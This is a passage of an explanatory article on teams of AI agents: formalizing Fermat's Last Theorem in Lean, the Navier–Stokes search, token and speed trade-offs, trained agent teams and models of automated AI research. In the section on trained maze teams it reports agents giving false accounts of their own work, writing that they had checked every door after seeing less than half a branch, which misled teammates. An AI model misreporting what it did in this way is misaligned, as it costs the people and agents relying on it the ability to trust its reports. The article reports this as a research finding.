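A wrong lemma therefore wastes time but doesn't make the result wrong. A mistake in the theorem's statement is more dangerous, because only someone who reads the statement will notice it. If the lead agent accidentally added the condition that n is greater than n + 1, Lean would accept a proof, since no number meets the condition and there is nothing to prove.

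Exact statements can also shorten the critical path. Suppose a proof has ten lemmas, each takes an agent five hours to prove, and each proof after the first uses the previous lemma. If agents wait for one lemma to be proved before starting the next, the job takes 50 hours however many agents there are. If a lead agent can write all ten statements in three hours, ten agents can then prove them at the same time, and the job takes eight hours. This requires the lead agent to work out all ten statements before any of them has been proved.

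### Statements that nobody can edit

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works badly to have a large team of agents fill in the placeholders in a shared set of files. When an agent changes one file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Earlier projects with thousands of agents merged all changes through a single queue, which became their bottleneck.

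The Prove2Me platform stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can edit a statement after publication. A proof may use any published statement, even one that nobody has proved yet. Once agents have proved every statement that a proof uses, the platform automatically marks that proof's theorem as proved.

One project on the platform formalized Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. The proof shows that if more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube are marked, at least one marked corner has √n or more marked neighbors. It rests mainly on three lemmas about matrices (grids of numbers), and an agent could prove one of these without loading the theorem about cubes. One agent proposed a proof that used a false lemma. A second agent disproved the lemma, and the first added a missing condition. The new version held, and the agents completed that part of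 the proof.

People still have to check that formal statements mean what they should. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully expressed the intended mathematics. On Prove2Me, people read the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the most important lemmas. Agents can add other lemmas without review, because a badly chosen lemma can waste effort but can't make a false theorem pass. The human readers don't need to know Lean, because an agent that has seen only the Lean code translates it back into ordinary mathematics for them to compare with the original source.

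### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalized a simplified version of the proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. The result contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics that it builds on.

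The agents made some progress in their first attempts, but failed after they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements in a task graph that agents can extend. Any agent could split a hard statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for existing results before proving something again. Prove2Me also made Lean compile faster. Anthropic made all these changes together, so the success doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

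According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They also occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement.

The agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones. On the ninth day, an agent found a false statement at about 10 a.m., and by 1 p.m. the team had corrected it and proved everything in that branch of the graph. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that one case was fine, and another agent found the mistake by computing that case. A project this large has to be able to make such repairs, because even if 99.9% of the statements were right the first time, about 30 would be false.

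The agents were poor judges of how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an important theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Another step they expected to take weeks took just over two hours. A schedule based on these estimates would have assigned agents badly. The agents didn't need estimates to divide the work using the shared graph, because one that finished early could take another open statement.

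At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day, an agent proved the last open statement. The agents had already written proofs of the statements that depended on it, so within seconds the platform marked them all as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Checking the whole proof

Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it used. Such checks alone can't rule out a circular argument, in which two lemmas are each used to prove the other. Anthropic therefore recompiled everything outside the platform, then built it as a single Lean project. A clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores.

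Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a proof that an empty piece of text equaled a non-empty one. One can prove anything from a contradiction like this, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic also ran its proof through a second checker, which other programmers had written independently in a different language, so a mistake would have had to get past both.

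Because the agents worked separately, they duplicated a lot of work. Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the proof, and Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. In the n³ − n example, the agents proving lemmas 1 and 2 might likewise both begin by showing that n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). This wastes tokens, but neither agent has to wait for the other.

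The proof is also hard to reuse, because it covers many famous theorems only in the special cases it needs. That doesn't weaken the final result, since its statement involves only whole numbers and their powers. But a mathematician who wanted Mazur's theorem for another purpose might have to formalize a more general version.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how Anthropic repeated the project with 1,000 agents. They finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. A lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a database that many agents could write to at once. Each agent worked on its own branch of the code and submitted its proofs to a common version, where a grader checked them.

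Computer hardware limited the size of the team before coordination did. A single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. It therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
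| Elapsed time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Output tokens per hour | 23 million | 70 million |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Statements supplied | The theorem | The theorem and 59 milestones |
| Proved lemmas from the September run | None | 47 |

The second team was about nine times as fast because it produced tokens three times as fast and needed only a third as many. Having more agents could explain the faster output but probably not the lower total, because larger teams usually need more tokens for the same result. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarizes an analysis by Toby Ord in which a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent.

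The savings more likely came from the newer model and the material Anthropic supplied. The September team had to work out the milestones and their definitions, and correct the ones it got wrong. The November team received 60 exact statements, the definitions they used and a one-sentence sketch of the route, so its lead agent could start handing out work almost immediately. The 47 proved lemmas saved further effort. To isolate the effect of team size, Anthropic would have to give teams of different sizes the same model and material.

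### Finding a proof that nobody knows

In both Fermat projects, the agents followed a proof that mathematicians had understood for decades, so they could expect the main lemmas to be true and to lead to the theorem. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the September result but a lot about what formalization can now do.

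For a new proof, the agents have to guess the lemmas. If a plan has 20 lemmas and each has a 99.5% chance of being true as stated, there is a 90% chance that all of them are. If each has a 90% chance, that falls to 12%. Even if all the lemmas are true, the plan may fail because one of them may be as hard to prove as the theorem. A thousand agents could then prove the other 19 in an afternoon without getting any closer to a proof. So the team has to search for a plan as well as carry it out, though it can try several plans at once.

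OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was a search of this kind. The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so. The agents proved that it need not, because its speed can grow without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Before anyone knew the answer, OpenAI gave some groups of agents versions of the problem that called for a proof and gave other groups versions that called for a disproof. Agents could send messages within their group.

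People made several important decisions during the work. They began with all the open Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and solved one of the easier ones, a question similar to the Navier–Stokes problem but about fluids without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received ideas from other groups in this way.

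OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Keeping the groups separate for a while may have prevented the kind of early convergence that Bakker observed when every agent could see every score.

The agents also built on work by people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their construction needed an outside force that wasn't smooth enough for the prize problem, so the main remaining step was to make the force smooth. Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster appears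 to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from work that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge did using its models, but OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release.

The successful group's 10,000 agents probably didn't all work for the full 88 hours. The researchers moved agents from other problems only after the Euler solution, which took about 50 hours, so those agents had at most about 38 hours left. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement who sent the 2.7 million messages or how the group's agents divided the work.

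Formal statements may have contributed little to that division. OpenAI reports that after the agents found the proof, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The Lean verification gave mathematicians good reason to trust the result, but it is weak evidence that exact statements help a team search for a new proof.

### Whether so many agents were necessary

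Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem didn't require a thousand agents, because dozens of agents had already done it with less help. Smaller teams have also completed other large formalizations. Anthropic reports that agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

Chen and colleagues describe six agents that wrote 151,000 lines of Lean from a textbook in 13 days, using two subscriptions at about $200 a month each. An earlier project used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines from a different textbook in seven days, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Comparing the two projects isn't a fair test of team size, because the six agents ran newer models and the books may differ in difficulty. The costs also come from different pricing systems.

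OpenAI reports no comparison showing that the Navier–Stokes work needed 10,000 agents. The team of nearly 100 solved a different problem. The larger team had the smaller team's solution to work from, ideas from other groups and, partway through, a further-trained model, and any of these might have mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI doesn't report giving the same help to a smaller group. That test could be expensive, since Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck puts the computing cost of the original effort at several million dollars.

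## What extra agents buy in time and results

If OpenAI had let a smaller group of agents run for longer, that group might also have settled the Navier–Stokes question. Anyone with a token budget can likewise let one agent use all the tokens over a long time, or divide them among many agents to finish sooner. A customer in a hurry can also pay more per token to run a single agent on hardware that makes it write faster.

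### How fast one agent can write

A language model writes its tokens one at a time because each one depends on the ones before it. It reads faster because the whole text already exists, so it can process thousands of tokens at once. This is why Zarov and colleagues assume that their model reads 300 times as fast as it writes.

To write a token, a server has to fetch the model's weights from memory and calculate with them. When it serves one agent, the fetching usually takes longer than the calculating. Copies of an agent all use the same weights, so the server can fetch them once and write one token for each of a hundred copies. Each copy still adds a little time, because the server also has to fetch that copy's stored context data. No copy can start its next token until the server has finished the current one for every copy.

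As an illustration, suppose a round takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for each agent.

| Agents served together | Tokens per second for each agent | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,091 |

With 100 agents, the server produces about 50 times as many tokens as with one, which makes tokens much cheaper, but each agent works at half speed. Growing the team from 100 to 1,000 agents on this server would get divisible work done less than twice as fast, while each step on the critical path would take over five times as long.

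When Jha and colleagues trained agents to search mazes together, the agents shared one server, which had limited room for their contexts and could generate text for only so many of them at a time. A few agents with long reasoning could keep their teammates waiting until most of the search was over. The researchers therefore limited each agent to 1,024 tokens per turn.

More servers solve the crowding, since each can hold its own copy of the weights. Speeding up a single agent requires many chips to share one copy, so that each fetches only part of it. The chips must then exchange partial results in every layer, which takes time however many chips there are. If fetching weights takes 8 of the 10 milliseconds and the exchanges take 2, ten times as many chips would make the agent 3.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here too, with the exchanges as the serial part, so no number of chips could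 make the agent more than five times as fast.

Servers can also have a small, fast model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. This saves a lot of time on predictable text and less on text that is hard to guess.

Parallel agents can use memory more efficiently than a single agent, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). An agent that does five independent subtasks in a row keeps the data from the first four in memory while it works on the fifth. If each subtask takes 20,000 tokens, its context holds 50,000 tokens on average, compared with 10,000 for each of five parallel agents. The five together need as much memory as the single agent, but for only a fifth of the time. A single agent could get the same saving by clearing its context between subtasks, provided it doesn't need the earlier results.

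### Ord's estimate of the price

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a team as a way of using more tokens to work faster. His *Swarm Scaling*, which Clark summarizes, uses the parallelisation exponent λ. A team of n agents is equivalent to n^λ agents that lose nothing by working together, so ten agents are equivalent to ten if λ is 1 and to about 3.2 if λ is 0.5. Models of economic growth use the same exponent for human researchers because, as Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes, doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress.

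Suppose one agent needs T tokens to reach a certain result. If each agent on a team of n writes t tokens, the team's effort is worth t × n^λ tokens from a lone agent. To match the lone agent, each therefore has to write t = T/n^λ. The agents write at the same time, so the elapsed time falls by the same factor, and the team as a whole writes n × t tokens:

elapsed time = 1/n^λ of the time one agent needs

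total tokens = n^(1 − λ) times the tokens one agent needs

In Ord's analysis, the team of four needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent, so in theory it could finish in half the time. This corresponds to λ = 0.5. Ord also estimates that ten times as many agents do three to five times as much work, which puts λ between about 0.48 and 0.70.

| Agents | Speedup if λ = 0.5 | Tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speedup if λ = 0.7 | Tokens if λ = 0.7 |
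|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 times | 2.6 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 times | 5 | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 | 10 times | 25 | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 times | 126 | 8 times |

Clark doesn't say which tasks the estimates come from or how large the largest team was, and both matter. Cursor's 20 agents with a locked file did the work of two or three, which implies a λ of only 0.23 to 0.37. In the Google-led comparison, some teams did worse than a single agent, so λ for that work would be negative. Ord's range therefore probably describes reasonably well-organized agents doing work that divides fairly well.

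Together, the formulas imply that a team needs S^((1 − λ)/λ) times as many tokens to work S times as fast. A tenfold speedup would take 2.7 times the tokens if λ is 0.7, and 10 times if λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.3, it would take 215 times the tokens and more than 2,000 agents.

Another way to save time is to run a single agent faster. In the server example, cutting the number of agents from 100 to 10 makes each agent 1.8 times as fast, but each token then takes up 5.5 times as much of the server's time. A team of four with λ = 0.5 would double the speed for twice the tokens, so it would save time while using less server time. On a chain of dependent steps, only the faster agent would help. A customer can also run a team of faster agents, and the speedups then multiply.

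Ord's comparison assumes that a lone agent can keep making good use of more tokens. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that it often couldn't, because models became less reliable as their contexts grew. If an agent stops making progress after a million tokens, a team may be the only way to make use of ten million. λ is then the wrong measure, because there is no lone agent for the team to match.

### Training a lead agent

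A team's λ can change because agents can learn to coordinate better. Most early teams relied on written instructions, such as Anthropic's rules about how many agents to start for each kind of question. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would replace such rules with training and might announce this within a year or two.

In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that decides for itself when to start other agents and what work to give them. The launch text, quoted by Willison, calls this "a self-directed agent swarm paradigm". Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, an article about a system built on Moonshot's method, explains that Moonshot trained only the lead agent and kept the others fixed. This makes training simpler. If the lead agent and the others were all changing, a better result could come from a better division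 of the work or from better workers, and it would be hard to know which to reinforce.

Moonshot measured elapsed time in critical steps. At each stage of a job, this measure adds the lead agent's own steps to those of the slowest agent it started:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + most steps by any other agent)

Suppose the lead agent takes 2 steps to plan a search and then starts three agents, which take 6, 10 and 12 steps. Combining their results takes 3 more steps. The team has taken 33 steps in total, but only 2 + 12 + 3 = 17 critical steps. Dividing the 28 steps of searching more evenly, into 9, 9 and 10, would reduce the critical steps to 15. Adding a fourth agent that did nothing useful wouldn't reduce them. A lead agent that learns to minimize critical steps therefore has to divide the work well, not just start more agents.

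Doubleword reports a headline result of 4.5 times lower latency than with a single agent. That speedup would take about 20 agents with λ = 0.5, or about nine with λ = 0.7. But the critical-steps measure doesn't count the tokens the other agents use, or account for each step taking longer on a crowded server.

### Training a whole team

Jha and colleagues trained every agent on teams that had no leader. Each team consisted of four copies of a small model, with 1.7 billion weights for the mazes and 0.6 billion for a second task. In that task, each agent received one number, such as "forty-two", and the team had to list all the numbers in order. The agents could message one another at any time, and they could see a teammate's number only if that teammate sent it.

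If at least one agent gave the right answer, every agent received the same reward:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used)

A team that succeeded using half its tokens scored 0.875, and a team that failed scored 0. The researchers ran eight teams on each problem, then trained the agents to be more likely to write what they had written in the better attempts and less likely to write what they had written in the worse ones.

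The main comparison for the mazes was with agents trained alone, which had the same number of practice attempts and the same allowance of 8,192 tokens each. In the test, four of them searched separately and succeeded as a group if any one found the exit. This comparison fairly tests whether communication helps, but it can't be used to estimate λ, because no lone agent received four agents' tokens.

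| How the agents were trained | Number task | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 93% | 90% |
| Individual rewards, with messages | 13% | 91% |
| Shared reward, without messages | not tested | 70% |
| Alone | not tested | 80% |
| By imitating successful teams | 35% | not tested |

With individual rewards, an agent was rewarded only if its own answer was right. In the mazes this worked just as well as a shared reward, because any agent could reach the exit and its teammates' reports helped it get there. In the number task, an agent that sent its number helped only its teammates. Late in training, agents that never sent their number were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, so training reinforced silence even though teams with a silent agent succeeded less often. The shared reward removed this conflict, and most teams that had it settled on one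 message from each agent.

In the mazes, the measured benefit of communication depended on the baseline. Communicating teams beat teams without messages by 19 percentage points but beat agents trained alone by only 9, and with four agents that smaller difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The teams without messages did badly because their agents tended to try the first door on the list, so they often followed one another down the same branch. Agents trained alone chose among the first three doors almost evenly, which spread them out without communication.

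The agents learned how to divide a maze from scripted examples, in which explorers claimed branches and reported dead ends. Teams solved 85% of the mazes after studying these examples, and 90% after the main training with the shared reward. Without the examples, trained teams solved 14% and agents trained alone solved 15%. In the number task, agents learned from the reward alone, although their instructions included an example of a suitable message.

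Agents could also mislead each other. In about a third of the maze teams that failed, at least one agent had read a false report that the branch with the exit was a dead end. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the rest. Many of the false reports came from agents that had seen less than half the branch but wrote that they had checked every door.

### Teams larger than those in training

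The researchers then tested the same agents in teams of up to 16 without retraining them. The number task gets harder as teams grow, because each new agent adds another number to collect. The success rate of teams with a shared reward fell from 93% with four agents to about 55% with eight, while the best alternative fell to about 2%. With twelve agents, teams with a shared reward were 18 percentage points ahead of the alternatives, and with sixteen every method did badly.

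If messages sometimes fail, larger teams will succeed less often. An agent on a team of N needs N − 1 numbers from others. If each number arrives and is recorded correctly with probability q, the agent has them all with probability q^(N − 1). For q = 0.98, that is 94% with four agents, 87% with eight and 74% with sixteen. The real teams' success rate fell much faster, so the agents must also have become less reliable at handling each number. Even in teams of four, most failures late in training came from agents that had received every number but wrote one down wrong.

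Larger teams did better in the mazes, but so did larger groups of independent agents. Communication gave teams of six a significant advantage of 7 points, but the difference was half a point with eight agents and zero with sixteen. When tested alone, an agent from a communicating team had a solve rate 8 points lower than an agent trained alone, so learning to cooperate seems to have made it somewhat worse at searching.

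### Naam's argument about harder problems

Communication mainly allowed the maze teams to reach a given success rate with fewer agents. This fits the futurist Ramez Naam's argument in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that extra agents are useful for speed but much less useful for solving harder problems. Naam writes that the gains on harder problems often shrink extremely quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs without better ways of dividing such problems.

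Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which populations of self-improving agents that could copy one another became more efficient than independent agents at the same cost, but not more effective. They also report that when a lone agent could think for as many tokens as an *Avalon-M1* team used, it recovered about three fifths of the team's gain. Zarov and colleagues hadn't trained a single agent on the same tasks, so some of the remaining two fifths may have come from training rather than teamwork.

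But the trained teams don't test Naam's claim very directly, because neither task was inherently too difficult for a lone agent with plenty of time. Any agent could have found the exit of the maze with enough tokens, since a complete search took at most 780 moves. No agent could have solved the number task alone, but only because the researchers had divided the numbers among the team. The work of Park and colleagues is a closer test, and it counts against Naam, because their four communicating agents did better than any single agent at writing a tiny digit-recognizing program.

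Part of the disagreement may be about units. Suppose an agent's success rate on some test rises by 10 percentage points each time it gets ten times as many tokens, and λ is 0.5. Ten agents, each with a full token allowance, then do as well as one agent with 3.2 times the allowance, so they raise the success rate by 5 points. A hundred agents raise it by 10 points and a million by 30. Measured in points, the returns are very poor, because going from 100,000 agents to a million adds only 5 points, the same as going from one to ten. But the million agents are still worth a thousand times as many tokens as one agent, so Ord and Naam could both be describing this team correctly.

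Naam charts the gains measured in experiments alongside those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. One chart extends to a billion agents and scales each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. The team in the example would reach 9 units if the curve showed its success rate, and about 14,600 if it showed what its agents were worth in tokens. So a huge gap between two curves means little unless both measure the same thing.

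Points also rise slowly for a single agent, which in the example would need a thousand times as many tokens to gain the same 30 points. Working as a team adds the loss from λ, which makes a million agents equivalent to a thousand.

### When speed brings better results

When there is a deadline, a faster team can also be more capable. If λ were 0.5 for the roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes team, 88 hours of their work would equal about a year of work by one agent. With λ = 0.7, it would equal about six years, and nobody has shown that a lone agent can stay on task for that long.

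Extra agents can also find better results by starting in different places. In Chai's simulations of searches for a training recipe, a search that starts well tends to end well. Chai scores each search by its best recipe, on a scale where 1 is an excellent result. A typical search reaches about 0.83, and about one in six reaches 0.95. Ten agents sharing one typical search reach 0.83 sooner but then find nothing better. Running ten separate searches takes as long as a single agent would, but gives an 84% chance that at least one search reaches 0.95.

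These are assumptions of the simulation. Chai fitted the shape of the task graphs to two real searches, but chose separately how much the searches would differ in promise. If real searches differ less, separate attempts will gain less. Copies of one model may also start their searches in similar ways.

### From four agents to a million

Results from small teams are weak evidence of how very large ones will perform. If four agents are twice as fast as one in an experiment, that result fits both Ord's formula with λ = 0.5 and Amdahl's law for a job that is one third serial.

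| Agents | Speedup if λ = 0.5 | Speedup if a third of the job is serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |

The two curves agree exactly at four agents and are still close at ten, where variation between runs could easily hide the difference. At a million agents, they differ by a factor of more than 300. Coordination could also grow with the number of pairs of agents, in which case the speedup would peak and then fall. Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than one would like and expects to revise the estimates as more arrives. Extending Ord's λ from small teams to very large ones requires the same caution.

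To tell these curves apart, researchers would have to run teams of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same tasks with the same model, and record how much the results improve as each team uses more tokens. They would also need tasks with plenty of room for improvement, unlike the mazes, which 16 independent agents nearly always solved.

Extending a curve to a billion agents also assumes that they all run today's model. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, isn't sure how much the argument matters while models are improving steadily. A better model can help with problems that every copy of the old one would have failed to solve.

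## AI research carried out by many copies

AI companies hope that agents will soon develop better models largely by themselves. How quickly that could happen depends partly on how well copies of an agent can share AI research, which includes both work that divides easily and work that has to wait for other steps to finish.

Suppose a company wants to train models on less data. Its agents read what others have tried, propose a change, write the code, run an experiment, interpret the result, choose what to try next and repeat the process.

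| Stage | Do more copies help? | What else limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A lot, since each copy can read different papers | Fitting the findings into one context |
| Proposing | Somewhat, but copies often have the same ideas | Variety among the copies |
| Coding | A lot, if the parts are separate | Merging and testing |
| Running experiments | Very little | Chips and training time |
| Interpreting | Somewhat, since copies can examine different results | Whether the score measures the right thing |
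| Choosing what comes next | Very little | Judgment, and results that haven't arrived yet |

### Waiting for experiments

Suppose one agent needs eight days for its own part of a round, and the experiment runs for another seven. A team that did the agent's part ten times as fast would shorten the round from 15 days to 7.8, but no team could get it below the seven days the experiment takes.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, considers experiments that take weeks or longer a significant bottleneck for AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two related obstacles: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months.

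If a company's chips can run 100 experiments at a time and its agents propose 1,000, 900 have to wait. Extra agents can still help by picking the most promising 100, or by designing smaller experiments that need fewer chips. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so someone eventually has to run the large experiment.

Large AI companies seem to have plenty of uses for their chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its new Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to one kind of training for Astra models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

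### More code and more tokens

Agents speed up coding more than they speed up research as a whole. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the overall effect with a standard economic formula. If coding takes up a share β of researchers' time, and they now produce M times as much code, then:

increase in research output = M^β

With β = 0.5, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. This assumes that agents help only with code.

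Under Amdahl's law, if coding took half of the time and became eight times as fast, the same research would go only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double the pace. METR's formula gives a higher figure because it allows extra code to partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

OpenAI has mostly measured inputs to research, such as token use. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in OpenAI's research department generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using over $7,000. Willison estimated from OpenAI's chart that the June figure was only about $150, and guessed that the later jump came when staff gained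 access to the model released as GPT-6 Astra.

Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase. It doesn't expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these measures.

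People still make many of the decisions. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very few of the agents' tokens, but that alone doesn't show that agents plan badly, because a plan can be a single page.

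Spending more on agents has also had limited benefits. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) describes agents as doing better than people on research tasks when the budget is small and worse when it is large. The benchmarks it cites date from 2024 and 2025, so the budget at which people start to do better has probably risen. If agents did better at every budget across all of AI research, METR would consider the research automated by many definitions.

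### Stepping on toes

Economists have modeled research with much the same equation since the 1990s:

rate of progress = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, which here means how good the methods for building AI are. The rate of progress is how much A rises in a year. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries make new ones easier to find if φ is positive, as when a better programming tool speeds up later work, and harder if φ is negative, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. With φ = 0.5, quadrupling A doubles the progress made each year but halves A's percentage growth rate, because A is now four times as large.

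λ is again the parallelisation exponent, applied here to researchers. Economists call the loss when λ is below 1 "stepping on toes", because researchers get in each other's way. For example, two laboratories may spend the same year making the same discovery. With λ = 0.5, restoring the percentage growth in the last example would take four times as many researchers.

If λ is 0.5, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast. A year's progress at the old pace would then take less than nine hours, at least until new ideas became harder to find. Making every copy think ten times as fast would help more than having ten times as many copies, because λ doesn't reduce the benefit of speed. Progress would be ten times as fast, provided the experiments sped up as well.

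### Estimates of λ

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from 2025, uses λ = 0.6, but notes that its authors know of no good evidence for the value. It asks what would happen if AI systems improved their own software with a fixed supply of chips. Since thinking is only one input to research, it multiplies λ by 0.5, the share of progress it attributes to thinking rather than experiments. The result, p, is the power to which the amount of parallel thinking is raised:

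p = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Forethought considers values of p from 0.15 to 0.6. For a millionfold increase in researchers, these imply:

| p | Increase in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8 times |
| 0.3 | 63 times |
| 0.6 | 4,000 times |

So even if its model is right, nobody knows whether a million times as many researchers would be enormously useful or only fairly useful.

Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on another number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If better software provides proportionally more AI researchers, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(p(1 − 1/r)). With Forethought's median estimates of p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 3.5% with each doubling. If r were 0.8, it would fall by about 5%.

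Forecasts can be sensitive to the exponent λ. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in an earlier forecasting model delayed full automation by about five years with its best-guess settings and by two years with more aggressive ones.

Data on human researchers may not be enough to determine λ for AI. When a field grows quickly, it often hires less able people and pays everyone more, so doubling its budget doesn't double its talent, which makes λ look low. Copies of an agent are all equally able, which suggests a higher λ for AI, but they are also more likely than people to have the same idea, which suggests a lower one. Ord's estimates for teams of agents, roughly 0.5 to 0.7, are close to Forethought's, but a team working on one job is a poor guide to an entire field.

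### Trammell's ceiling

A fixed λ of any size leads to absurd conclusions for large enough teams. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. Today's engineers can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many join the team, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times.

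The equation has no such limit. Suppose 100 engineers could double the factory's productivity in a year. Ten minutes is about 1/52,560 of a year, so if λ = 0.5 and we ignore φ, the equation implies that 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes.

Trammell, who heads economics at the research institute Epoch AI, therefore treats effective research effort as the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. If a field's tools can make use of only 10,000 researchers, the next 990,000 add nothing until the tools improve.

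Cursor's programming agents and Anthropic's Fermat agents both worked together badly until the companies improved how the agents divided and shared their work. These examples suggest that coordination limits how much agents can do together and that a few months of engineering can raise that limit a lot, but they don't show how many more times it can be raised this way.

What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose the conventional model predicts an intelligence explosion, with progress that keeps accelerating. Trammell then distinguishes three cases:

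| How fast the tools for parallel work improve | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The explosion goes ahead as the conventional model predicts |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

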